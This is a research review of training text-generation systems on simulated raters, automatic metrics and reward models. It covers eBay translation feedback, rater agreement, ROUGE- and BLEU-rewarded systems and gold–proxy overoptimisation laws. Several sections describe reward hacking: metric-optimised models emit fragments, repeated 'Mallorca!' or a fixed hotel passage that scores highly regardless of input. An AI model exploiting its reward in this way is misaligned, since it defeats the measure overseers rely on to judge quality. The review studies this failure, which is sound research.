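The eBay researchers had more success with data from people who were not rating anything. A shopper types a query in Spanish, the site translates it into English to find products, and the shopper clicks on one of the translated titles. The query then gives the shopper's own words for the product. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). The site translated "candado" as "lock", but translated "lock" in a product title as "cerradura", when the shopper's own word would have been better.

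Kreutzer and colleagues used this to give each word of a translated title a reward of 1 if it matched a word in the query and 0 otherwise. They also trained the system to imitate the stored titles, because training on the reward alone would produce titles made up only of query words. They used 164,065 clicks, the 15% left after they removed cases where the query or the search had probably gone wrong.

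The resulting system had a BLEU of 34.52, six points above the untrained one. A system rewarded for imitating the same titles, without using the queries, had already reached 34.39, so the queries added 0.13 points. They had a larger effect on the match between titles and queries, which rose from 63.2% to 68.1%. That measure counts the same matches as the reward, so the evaluation is partly circular. However, BLEU did not fall, so the system was not making the rest of the title worse to fit in query words.

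It makes sense that searches are more informative than star ratings, because someone looking for a bicycle lock has a reason to choose their search terms carefully, whereas a shopper can click on a star without reading the translation.

### How much people agree about translations

Agreement between translation raters is often low, especially among non-professionals, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. But recent agreement figures vary too much for any single noise level to represent human raters.

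How well human raters agree depends partly on their training. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), which concerns a language of northeast India, two trained evaluators rated 50 translations with a kappa of 0.67, but agreement with an untrained native speaker was only 0.13. Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. Annotators in *LQM* (2026) agreed better about the type of a translation error (0.68) than about how serious it was (0.43), and rating a translation out of five stars requires judging seriousness. By contrast, *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026) reports correlations above 0.9 between its annotators' scores.

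The study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler is the most useful for simulation because its raters judged some translations twice. Sixteen students fluent in German and English rated translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared pairs. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Feedback | Agreement between raters | Agreement of raters with themselves |
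|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Preferences | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The noisy oracles in the previous sections draw each error independently around a score that all raters share. If people made errors this way, a rater would agree with their own earlier answer no more often than with someone else's. When the students gave preferences, they agreed with themselves about twice as well as with one another. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from lasting differences between people, which random noise does not represent.

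These translations may have been easier to judge than most, because the researchers selected the 400 pairs whose two translations differed most in how closely they matched the reference, as measured by shared character sequences. The students still had trouble with pairs that were similar or equally bad. They disagreed, for example, about a pair in which almost the only difference was that one translation said "offered the people something" and the other said "offered people anything".

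In their 2020 review, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence cite this study as evidence against the common belief that people find comparisons easier than ratings. They report agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, but these figures exclude the least consistent raters, leaving eight of the sixteen who gave ratings and five of the fourteen who compared pairs. Among all the raters, agreement was almost equal, and the students found comparisons slightly easier, scoring them 5.7 for ease on a ten-point scale against 4.8 for ratings. The data support a weaker conclusion, that comparisons were no more reliable than ratings in this task.

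Low agreement between individuals need not prevent learning, because a researcher can average their answers. If single ratings have a reliability of α, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters as

kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With an α of 0.28, the reliability of the average score is 0.44 for two raters and 0.86 for sixteen, so averaging sixteen mediocre raters can give a fairly dependable score. On eBay, two thirds of the titles had only one rating.

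Standardising each rater's scores removes differences between strict and lenient raters, but it can also hide real agreement. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026), standardising lowered agreement on translation quality (alpha) from 0.79 to 0.51. This could happen if some raters received worse translations than others, because standardising would give both sets the same average score.

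A better procedure can also make people more reliable. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that human error annotations improved when someone checked them a second time, and when raters started from errors that an automatic system had marked. The automatic help requires no extra human work, but the resulting judgments are no longer fully independent of automatic metrics, which matters if researchers use them to check a simulated rater.

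### Ratings of 800 translations

After measuring agreement, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used the students' feedback to adapt a general translation system to TED talks. This feedback worked about as well as simulated feedback, whereas the eBay star ratings had not. The system had a BLEU score of 27.0 before it was adapted.

| Training | Simulated feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 800 ratings, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
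| Estimator trained on ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| Estimator trained on preferences | 27.8 | 27.8 |

Unlimited simulated ratings raised BLEU to 32.5. The estimators, which rate new translations in place of people, achieved only about a fifth of that gain.

The near-tie between simulated and human feedback is weak evidence, because all the estimators learned mostly from the 90,000 extra translations with sentence-BLEU scores described earlier. The two columns would probably have been very close even if the students' ratings had contributed nothing. An estimator trained on the 90,000 translations alone would have shown whether the ratings helped, but the study doesn't include one. The advantage of ratings over preferences may also come from the extra data, which took the form of ratings in one case and preferences in the other.

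Learning directly from the 800 ratings avoids this problem, and both kinds of feedback then give the same score, 27.5. But half of the 800 translations came from a system that had already learned from TED references. In the eBay study, imitating translations from a better-adapted system raised BLEU by several points regardless of how they were rated, and some of the half-point gain here could also come from imitation. A run with shuffled ratings, like the one in the eBay study, would have shown how much.

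Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler scored the final translations with BLEU and two other metrics that compare translations with references. Such metrics give an advantage to feedback that also came from references, and they can miss real improvements. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes a case in which BLEU fell but crowdworkers found that the translations left out less of the original meaning. Kreutzer and colleagues did not ask anyone to compare the final translations, so their study shows that human ratings can raise BLEU, but not whether people would notice the difference.

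### Summaries learned from real answers

Researchers in summarisation did ask people to judge the final summaries. In *APRIL*, Gao, Meyer and Gurevych trained their own method and the older one, SPPI, on ten answers from a perfect oracle on three topics. Seven people then compared the two summaries of each topic, and all seven preferred APRIL's for every topic.

This is a stronger preference than the simulated scores would suggest. With ten perfect answers, the average gap between the two methods' hidden scores was 0.6 to 0.9 on the ten-point scale, depending on the dataset. At such a gap, a rater with the logistic noise that the researchers later fitted to twelve people would prefer APRIL's summary only about 60% of the time. But the three pairs may have had larger gaps than average, and 21 judgments about three pairs are much less informative than judgments about 21 pairs. The people also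 took no part in training, so the test could not show whether APRIL learns well from human answers.

The journal version filled that gap with the comparison described earlier, in which seven people chose between a summary APRIL had learned from their own ten answers and one made without feedback. In a further test, seven people compared some of the APRIL summaries with SPPI summaries learned from two other users' answers. The table shows how often people chose APRIL's summary and how often the fitted oracle would have chosen it.

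| Topic | Over no feedback: people | Over no feedback: oracle | Over SPPI: people | Over SPPI: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin's Checkpoint Charlie | 85.7% | 65.9% | 50% | 40.2% |
| Clinton's impeachment | 71.4% | 60.7% | 82% | 75.3% |
| John Lennon | 57.1% | 42.6% | 75% | 60.4% |

Gao, Meyer and Gurevych report that the human and simulated percentages correlate at .953 in the comparison with no feedback and at .974 in the comparison with SPPI. They conclude that this confirms the oracle's validity. But each correlation is calculated from only three points. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least as strong as .953, positive or negative, about one time in five (p = .197), and one at least as strong as .974 about one time in seven (p = .145). *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), which also correlates only three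 systems, presents its figures only as an indication of whether the rankings agree.

A simulated rater can also have a consistent error even when its choices correlate highly with people's. In all six comparisons, people chose APRIL's summary more often than the oracle would have, by 7 to 20 percentage points. The oracle predicted the wrong winner for Lennon in the comparison with no feedback, and for Checkpoint Charlie it favoured SPPI's summary, while people were evenly split.

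The mismatch between ROUGE and people's wishes mentioned earlier is a more likely explanation for this pattern than too much simulated noise. Less noise would have moved every prediction further from 50%, making the oracle even more wrong about Lennon and Checkpoint Charlie. The samples are very small, though. Even if the oracle's percentages were exactly right for the comparison with no feedback, APRIL would still win at least 15 of the 21 choices about 12% of the time by chance.

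The people who compared APRIL with SPPI were mostly reading summaries learned from someone else's answers. Their preference suggests that APRIL makes better use of ten answers than SPPI does, but it provides little evidence about whether APRIL adapts to individual readers. To test that, researchers would have to give each person one summary learned from their own answers and one from a stranger's.

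### Why rankings carried over better than sizes

APRIL beat SPPI with both perfect and noisy simulated raters, and with human raters. This is probably because SPPI's main weaknesses, such as using each answer only once, don't depend on who answers the questions. Similarly, a system that learns directly from 800 ratings overfits to those 800 translations whether the ratings come from students or from BLEU. When a method loses for reasons like these, a simulated rater can reveal the problem even if it imitates people poorly.

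The size of a gain depends much more on the rater. With ten answers from the fitted oracle, the average ROUGE scores of APRIL and SPPI differ by only 0.2 to 0.3 on the ten-point scale. The fitted oracle would prefer APRIL's summary in about 53% of such comparisons. People preferred it in 69%, averaged over the three topics. Part of the difference comes from the choice of topics, since the oracle's average for those summaries was 59%. The simulation underestimated the benefit to people here, whereas in the eBay study simulation predicted a gain of two or three BLEU points that did not appear.

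The eBay study also shows that a ranking of methods from simulation no longer holds when the real feedback is unrelated to quality, because making better use of such feedback gives a method no advantage. DC clearly beat DPM in simulation, but neither improved on the untrained system when trained on the real star ratings. After this training, DC's translations needed 64 edits per 100 words to match the references, up from 58 before.

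Rankings of individual outputs are less reliable than rankings of methods, especially now that translation systems are good and produce outputs of similar quality. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) asked one professional linguist per language pair to rate five systems' translations of 200 texts. They checked how often the translation with the highest metric score was among the linguist's favourites. For the combination of learned metrics they chose for building training data, this happened in 47.0% of cases from English to German and 48.7% from Chinese to English.

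Those similar figures aren't directly comparable, because the linguists could give several translations the same top rating. Based on the number of top ratings, a random choice would have succeeded about 27% of the time for German and about 40% for Chinese. For Chinese, always choosing Google Translate would have succeeded at least 57% of the time, which is better than the metric. Some of the failures may come from inconsistent ratings rather than from the metric, but there is no way to tell with only one linguist per language pair.

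Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless used the metric as a simulated rater. For each of 18,000 texts, they paired the translations with the highest and lowest scores, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model on these preferences. They then tested it on pairs of translations that each linguist had judged best and worst. The model gave the better translation a higher probability in 53.25% of pairs before training and 59.5% after, so preferences from a flawed metric had moved it towards the linguists' judgments. But training it only to imitate the highest-scoring translations brought it to 58.5%. As on eBay, most of the benefit came from training on good translations, and the comparisons added little.

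## What happens when a system is trained to maximise a metric?

A system trained to maximise a metric nearly always scores higher on it, but people may rate its output better, the same or much worse. The outcome depends on what the metric ignores, how far the system is optimised for it, and whether anything else in the training keeps the text readable.

### How a metric becomes a training signal

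A metric used as a reward gives the learner the hidden score itself, without noise, as often as it asks.

ROUGE and BLEU depend on which words the system outputs. A tiny change in the system's parameters usually leaves those words unchanged, so the score gives the training algorithm no slope to follow. Policy gradient methods work with the probabilities of outputs instead, which do change smoothly. The slope of the expected reward is the average, over outputs y sampled from the system, of

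(r(y) − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

Here r(y) is the metric's score for y, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. The baseline b is a typical reward, such as the running average in the eBay study, so only outputs that score above it become more probable. The basic version of this algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and needs only one sampled output per text.

Minimum risk training, the main alternative in translation, samples a set of outputs for each text and gives each one a share

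Q(y) = π(y|x)^α / (sum of π(y′|x)^α over the sampled set)

It then maximises the sum of Q(y) × r(y), where a larger share Q(y) for one sampled output means smaller shares for the others. The constant α controls how closely the shares follow the system's own probabilities. This method needs several ratings for every text, so it works better with ratings from metrics than from people.

Both methods normally start after likelihood training, which raises the probability of each word in a reference given the words before it.

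### Why optimisation finds a metric's mistakes

Suppose a metric's scores follow a bell curve and have a linear relationship with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.3. The output with the highest score out of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on the metric, and 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 standard deviations above the mean in human ratings. For the highest-scoring output out of 2,000, these figures are 3.4 and 1.0. The gain on the metric is about three times the gain in human ratings, but more optimisation still improves the ratings.

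A metric's correlation with human ratings may not hold once a system is trained to maximise that metric. Researchers measure the correlation on the outputs of ordinary systems, which are mostly grammatical. Among these outputs, summaries that share more words with the reference summary also tend to be more informative. A jumble of likely keywords would share many words with the reference too, but ordinary systems rarely produce one, so jumbles hardly affect the measured correlation. Training on the metric can lead a system to produce such jumbles, because any quality the metric ignores, such as grammar, can get worse without lowering the reward.

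### ROUGE as a reward for summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a system that writes summaries in its own words. They used the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs about 300,000 news articles with short highlights that serve as reference summaries. The reward was ROUGE-L, and the baseline was the ROUGE-L score of the summary the system produces by taking the most likely word at each step.

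Five crowdworkers then rated each system's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10. They saw the article, the reference and the competing summaries side by side, without knowing which summary was which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

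The system with the highest ROUGE score was rated worst on both scales by human raters. Its summaries often trailed off into fragments. A summary about the racing driver Jenson Button ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-trained system's summary of the same article scored 41.58. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

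*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that a system trained to maximise ROUGE raises its score by losing what likelihood training taught it about language. The third row of the table supports this. When Paulus and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the likelihood and ROUGE losses, the summaries became slightly more readable than with likelihood training alone. ROUGE can therefore be a useful reward if something else keeps the summaries grammatical.

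Another way to keep summaries grammatical is to limit what the reward can change. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), a ROUGE reward trains only the component that selects sentences from the article, and a separately trained component rewrites them. Crowdworkers ranked the resulting summaries of 100 articles above those of an earlier supervised system for relevance and readability.

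A third approach adds other rewards to ROUGE. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) also rewards summaries for important phrases and for statements that follow logically from the reference. People preferred its summaries to those of an earlier supervised system. They did not compare them with summaries from a system trained on ROUGE alone, so the study doesn't show that the extra rewards helped.

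### Learning the reward from people instead

*APRIL* used a ROUGE-based simulated user, and three of its researchers soon helped to test a replacement for ROUGE. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with each summary rated by five crowdworkers. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.29 with the average ratings. A summary counted as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the best two of the five for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-2 identified as good, 41% met this definition.

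A small network was then trained on the ratings using the Bradley–Terry formula. It takes the article and the summary as input and needs no reference summary. On summaries it had not seen, its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it scored as good were also good according to the ratings.

The most direct test compared two versions of the select-and-rewrite system just described, one trained with its original reward and the other with the learned reward. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

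| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average human rating | Articles on which it rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
| learned from ratings | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

Six summaries repeated themselves when ROUGE was the reward, compared with two when the reward was learned. The sample is small, but the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006). Böhm and colleagues also stopped only the learned-reward version from adding sentences once a summary reached 1.2 times the reference's length. They chose that limit to match the original's typical length, so it probably explains little of the gap.

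Their second experiment, with summaries copied from the article, is harder to interpret. Five people gave the learned-reward system an average score of 2.52 and two ROUGE-trained systems 2.27 and 1.66. The gap between the two ROUGE-trained systems was larger than the gap between the better one and the learned-reward system. The learned-reward system's score also doesn't reflect the learned reward alone, because the researchers added a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences and set its size by reading the results.

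*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a cleaner comparison, using Reddit posts. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from one language model and kept the one that scored highest, either by ROUGE or by one of three reward models trained on people's comparisons. The language model was not trained on these scores, so differences between learning algorithms could not affect the result. Labellers then compared the selected summaries with reference summaries. As the number of samples grew, summaries selected by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, than those selected by any of the reward models. Too much selection by a reward model also makes summaries worse (see the next section).

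The same study shows how a metric can help early in a system's development but become useless once the system is good. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries written by the supervised models. On pairs written by a model trained with human feedback, ROUGE agreed with them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed about 62% of the time.

The references can also be poor targets. On CNN/Daily Mail, labellers rated the references 5.54 out of 7 for overall quality and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The three sentences are about 50% longer, but they still scored 5.68 after adjustment for length. The researchers examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred the three sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references are highlights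 that journalists write for readers who have already seen the headline. A system with a perfect ROUGE score would reproduce these faults, and labellers would rate it no higher than a program that copies the article's opening.

### BLEU as a reward for translations

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the best-known early test in translation. Google's researchers first trained their system on references, then continued with a mixture of the likelihood objective and a GLEU reward. GLEU, a variant of BLEU for single sentences, is the smaller of two shares: the share of the output's word sequences that occur in the reference, and the share of the reference's word sequences that occur in the output.

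For English to French, this raised a single system's BLEU score from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development data but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test data. The researchers then combined eight French systems and asked people to rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6.

| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
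| neural system, likelihood training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| neural system, then GLEU reward | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| human translators | – | 4.82 |

Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the ratings by 0.59. At that rate, the further gain of 0.81 BLEU points would have raised the ratings by about 0.14, but they fell by 0.02.

The researchers offered three explanations: 500 sentences may be too few, the BLEU gain may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people see as quality. The experiment can't distinguish between them. Because of this result, Google left the reward stage out of its experiments on its own production data. Unlike the ROUGE-only summaries, these translations did not become noticeably worse, perhaps because training still included the likelihood objective.

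### Does the reward do the work?

Even a real BLEU gain might not come from the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) continued training a German-to-English system using REINFORCE with a BLEU-based reward, which raised its BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, regardless of quality, BLEU rose to 30.72.

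A constant reward contains no information about translation, so the researchers proposed another cause, that training makes the system's probabilities more peaked. Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of 0.9 and the reward is always 1. The system samples that word nine times out of ten, and each time the update raises the word's internal score by 0.1 units. It samples a different word one time in ten, and the update lowers the most likely word's score by 0.9 units. The changes cancel on average, but most individual updates raise the score of the most likely word. A translation system meets each exact context only a few times in training, so in most contexts it never samples a different word and the score is never lowered.

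The system's probabilities became more peaked. With the BLEU reward, their average entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Peaking alone doesn't change which word is most likely, but it could still alter translations indirectly, because systems usually compare several partial translations at once and because all contexts share the same parameters.

Choshen and colleagues also argued that the reward could have little effect in the training time available. They simulated choosing a single word from a vocabulary of about 30,000, with the highest reward for one correct word. REINFORCE made that word the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most likely. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely moved in a million steps. In their real system, the correct word was fourth or lower in about half the cases where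 it wasn't already first.

The proof that the usual version of minimum risk training does not maximise the expected reward is less worrying than it sounds. In the proof's one-parameter example, the method settles near 0.295 instead of the best value, 0.25, but this lowers the expected reward only from 0.5625 to 0.560.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the constant reward had done so well because the system had little left to learn, since Choshen and colleagues had given it feedback on the same data it had trained on. Kiegeland and Kreutzer tested this setup and another, in which a system trained on general WMT data received simulated ratings of its translations of TED talks. The table shows BLEU scores on new TED talks.

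| Reward | System trained on TED talks | System trained on other texts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| constant | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU, minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

Informative rewards added between 2 and 7 points on new material, where the constant reward added nothing. No reward helped much on familiar material. A lower learning rate made constant rewards less harmful, but their average gain was still only 0.09. Training on the TED references raised the score to 29.38, so minimum risk training achieved about three quarters of that gain without showing the system a reference.

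Peakedness can't explain these results. On the new material, the constant reward made the distributions more peaked than any other method did. The average probability of the most likely word rose by 115%, compared with 89% for the plain BLEU reward, yet only the BLEU reward improved the translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that correct words could move up from low ranks, especially when the system sampled more varied outputs.

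The baseline also makes a large difference. BLEU is never negative, so without a baseline, training pushes up the probability of every sampled translation, only less so for bad ones. Subtracting the running average lets training push down the probability of bad translations, which raised the score on the new material by almost two BLEU points.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer's argument is more convincing, at least where the ratings contain something new. The eBay simulation in the previous section supports it, because shuffling the simulated ratings removed their benefit. But the constant-reward run is still a valuable control. Without it or a shuffled run, a gain of half a BLEU point in a simulation doesn't show that the system learned anything from its rater.

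The dispute also concerns only BLEU, which was both the training reward and the final evaluation metric. The dispute established that a system can learn from a BLEU reward, but nobody asked people whether the translations were better.

### Learned metrics and universal translations

Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET match human ratings better than BLEU does, which makes them attractive as rewards. In a case from the previous section, a system trained to maximise a learned metric scored lower on BLEU, but crowdworkers found that it left out less of the meaning. However, learned metrics can also fail in ways that BLEU, which counts matching words, does not.

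In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used minimum risk training to optimise translation systems for one metric at a time, in six language directions. They scored 12 candidate translations per sentence and tracked how the other metrics changed.

When an English-to-German translation system was trained to maximise BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15%, while its BLEU score fell to zero and its COMET score became negative. The system had learned to produce a German passage that praises a hotel's location and staff, twice over, in clumsy language with a made-up word for "helpful". BLEURT compares a translation with a reference and does not use the source text. It gave this passage 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader constant sunshine. The system produced one of the two most common versions of the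 passage for 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, regardless of the English text.

Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations. They also found them for BARTScore, a metric based on the probability a language model assigns to the text. The system trained to maximise BARTScore repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

They trace the hotel passage partly to the translation system's training data, which contains many near-identical hotel reviews, so the system produces such sentences easily. BLEURT's training data comes partly from translation corpora and may have the same bias. For BARTScore, they blame the design, since a metric based on probability tends to give high scores to text that is easy to generate.

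Neither fault would be obvious from a correlation with human ratings. Stopping at the best checkpoint, the usual safeguard, would not have helped either, because the collapsed system had the highest BLEURT score. The problem also depended on the language. Optimising BLEURT for translation into English also improved scores on COMET and other learned metrics.

COMET worked better as a reward. In English-to-German translation, COMET scores rose by 13% and BLEU scores fell by 15%. The system may have produced good translations that used different words than the references, or it may have exploited COMET in a subtler way. Yan and colleagues had no human ratings to determine which, and they acknowledge that comparing metrics can't reveal a fault that all of them share.

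They tested two remedies for the BLEURT collapse. The first mixed in the likelihood objective, as in the summarisation and Google experiments. With 40% to 60% of the weight on likelihood, the word-based metrics stayed stable and the learned ones improved. The second combined BLEURT with another metric, either COMET or BERTScore, which compares words by meaning. This works because the hotel passage scores well only on BLEURT. With either metric added, the repeated sentences disappeared and the translations were as varied as the references.

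### Grading with a relative of the training metric

The BLEURT collapse was easy to see because the other metrics fell. A collapse is harder to see when the metric used for grading has the same faults as the one used for training.

Suppose that two metrics, A and B, are each the sum of true quality, an error they share, and an error of their own. If all these parts vary equally and independently, choosing outputs by A raises each of A's three parts by the same amount. When A rises by 3 points, B rises by 2, one from quality and one from the shared error. Half of B's gain is therefore error, compared with two thirds of A's.

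Such shared errors are likely because learned metrics have much in common. Yan and colleagues found that scores moved together most closely during training when the metrics were built on the same language model. This was true of BLEURT and BERTScore, and of COMET and UniTE.

Pombal and colleagues tested a mild form of metric-based training, using the metric only to choose the training data. They selected 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, either at random or with one of three metrics that need no reference translation, and trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each selection. They graded the English-to-Chinese results with BLEU and with related metrics that do use a reference. One of these, MetricX, is a learned metric from Google that counts errors, so lower scores are better.

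| Data selected by | BLEU | COMET | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance | 21.70 | 76.78 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| COMETKiwi | 26.16 | 79.28 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| xCOMET | 24.16 | 77.51 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 23.07 | 78.74 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

Selecting the data improved the scores from all four graders, which is fairly good evidence that it helped. But each learned metric gives its highest score to the model whose data was selected with a related metric. If a laboratory had used only one learned metric, its conclusion about which selection method is best would have depended on which metric it chose.

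The distortion is larger when a metric is used to pick the final translations. Pombal and colleagues compared translations selected using COMET with the same system's ordinary ones. Where the selected translation scored no better on chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, its COMET score was still almost 2 points higher on average. Normally, when two systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

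This affected the 2024 WMT competition, where a system that selected its translations with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not with human judges. In English-to-Chinese translation, for example, the judges placed GPT-4 first.

Pombal and colleagues could test several remedies because people had rated the competing systems. For every pair of systems that included the COMET-selected one, they measured how closely each metric's confidence about which system was better matched the human judges' confidence. A value of 1 means a perfect match.

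| Method of grading | All pairs | Pairs with another strong system |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, used for selection | .828 | .678 |
| xCOMET | .820 | .648 |
| MetricX | .822 | .652 |
| chrF | .596 | .456 |
| AutoRank, an average of several metrics | .820 | .648 |
| MintAdjust | .828 | .685 |

Grading the translations with a learned metric other than COMET did not help. xCOMET and MetricX agreed with the judges slightly less than COMET did, even though COMET had selected the translations. Averaging several metrics was no better. Word- and character-based metrics are less likely to share COMET's errors, but the character-based chrF was too inaccurate for this to help.

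MintAdjust, Pombal and colleagues' own remedy, trains a statistical model to predict COMET from other metrics' scores, using translations from a system that did not use metrics for selection. The model's prediction then replaces the real COMET score for the suspect translations. This was the best method in the table, but it beat uncorrected COMET by only .0001 on all pairs and .007 on the strong ones. A version that used only reference-based metrics and was trained on all the other systems improved more, reaching .866. However, the researchers found it by comparing 18 versions on the same data, so the gain may not hold on other data.

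Combining metrics thus worked much better as a reward for Yan and colleagues than as a grader for Pombal and colleagues. A second metric in the reward only has to give a low score to absurd outputs such as the hotel passage. A grader has to pick the better of two good systems, and the errors that learned metrics share may be as large as the difference in quality between the systems. This evidence on grading also comes from only one system, which used a metric to select its translations. Pombal and colleagues expect the distortion to be weaker when a metric is used only in training, but they had too few human ratings to test this for systems trained on a metric's preferences.

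## What do we learn when a large reward model plays the human?

A large reward model can label far more comparisons than people could, and can then grade every output of the trained system. Training a smaller reward model on a limited number of these labels, then optimising a system against it, shows how the two models' scores diverge. Such experiments show much less about people, because they rely on the assumption that people resemble a larger model of the same kind.

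### The gold–proxy protocol

To study overoptimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human labellers with the 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model introduced in the first section, which OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system. Their protocol has five steps:

1. Take a language model that has learned to follow instructions from human-written examples. This is the initial policy, and it usually had 1.2 billion parameters.
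2. Sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, and mark the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
3. Train proxy reward models on the other 90,000 pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimise the policy's answers for the score of one proxy.
5. Grade the optimised answers with the gold model.

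The labels contain no noise and always match the gold model's preferences. The researchers also tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but this made the results noisier. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

They used two methods for the fourth step. Best-of-n selection samples n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters, here using the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm.

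### How far has the policy moved?

To compare light and heavy optimisation, the researchers measured how far the optimised policy π had moved from the initial policy π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of

ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

over outputs y sampled from the optimised policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and grows as the optimised policy favours outputs that the initial one rarely produced. Since KL behaves like a squared distance, the fitted laws use its square root, d.

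For best-of-n, KL follows from n alone. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the initial policy's answers with a lower proxy score. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers has rank u with a probability density of n × u^(n−1), so its KL is the average of ln n + (n − 1) × ln u. For the highest of n random ranks, ln u averages −1/n, which gives

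KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-16, KL = ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84, so d is about 1.35.

| n | KL | d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Going from 16 samples to 60,000 only slightly more than doubles the distance. Selection can therefore move a short distance with little computation, but needs far more to move a long way.

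### The two fitted laws

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score R fits

R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it fits

R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, a sets how fast the score rises at first and b how soon the gains run out.

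The score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a score of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance of the peak.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b × ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a score of b × exp(a/b − 1). The best-of-n score returns to zero at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement learning score at about 2.7 times.

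With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Best-of-16 already reaches 0.99, or 79% of the peak. With 60,000 samples, about 40 times as much computing as the peak requires, the score falls to 1.16.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning law is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near that point, but the researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

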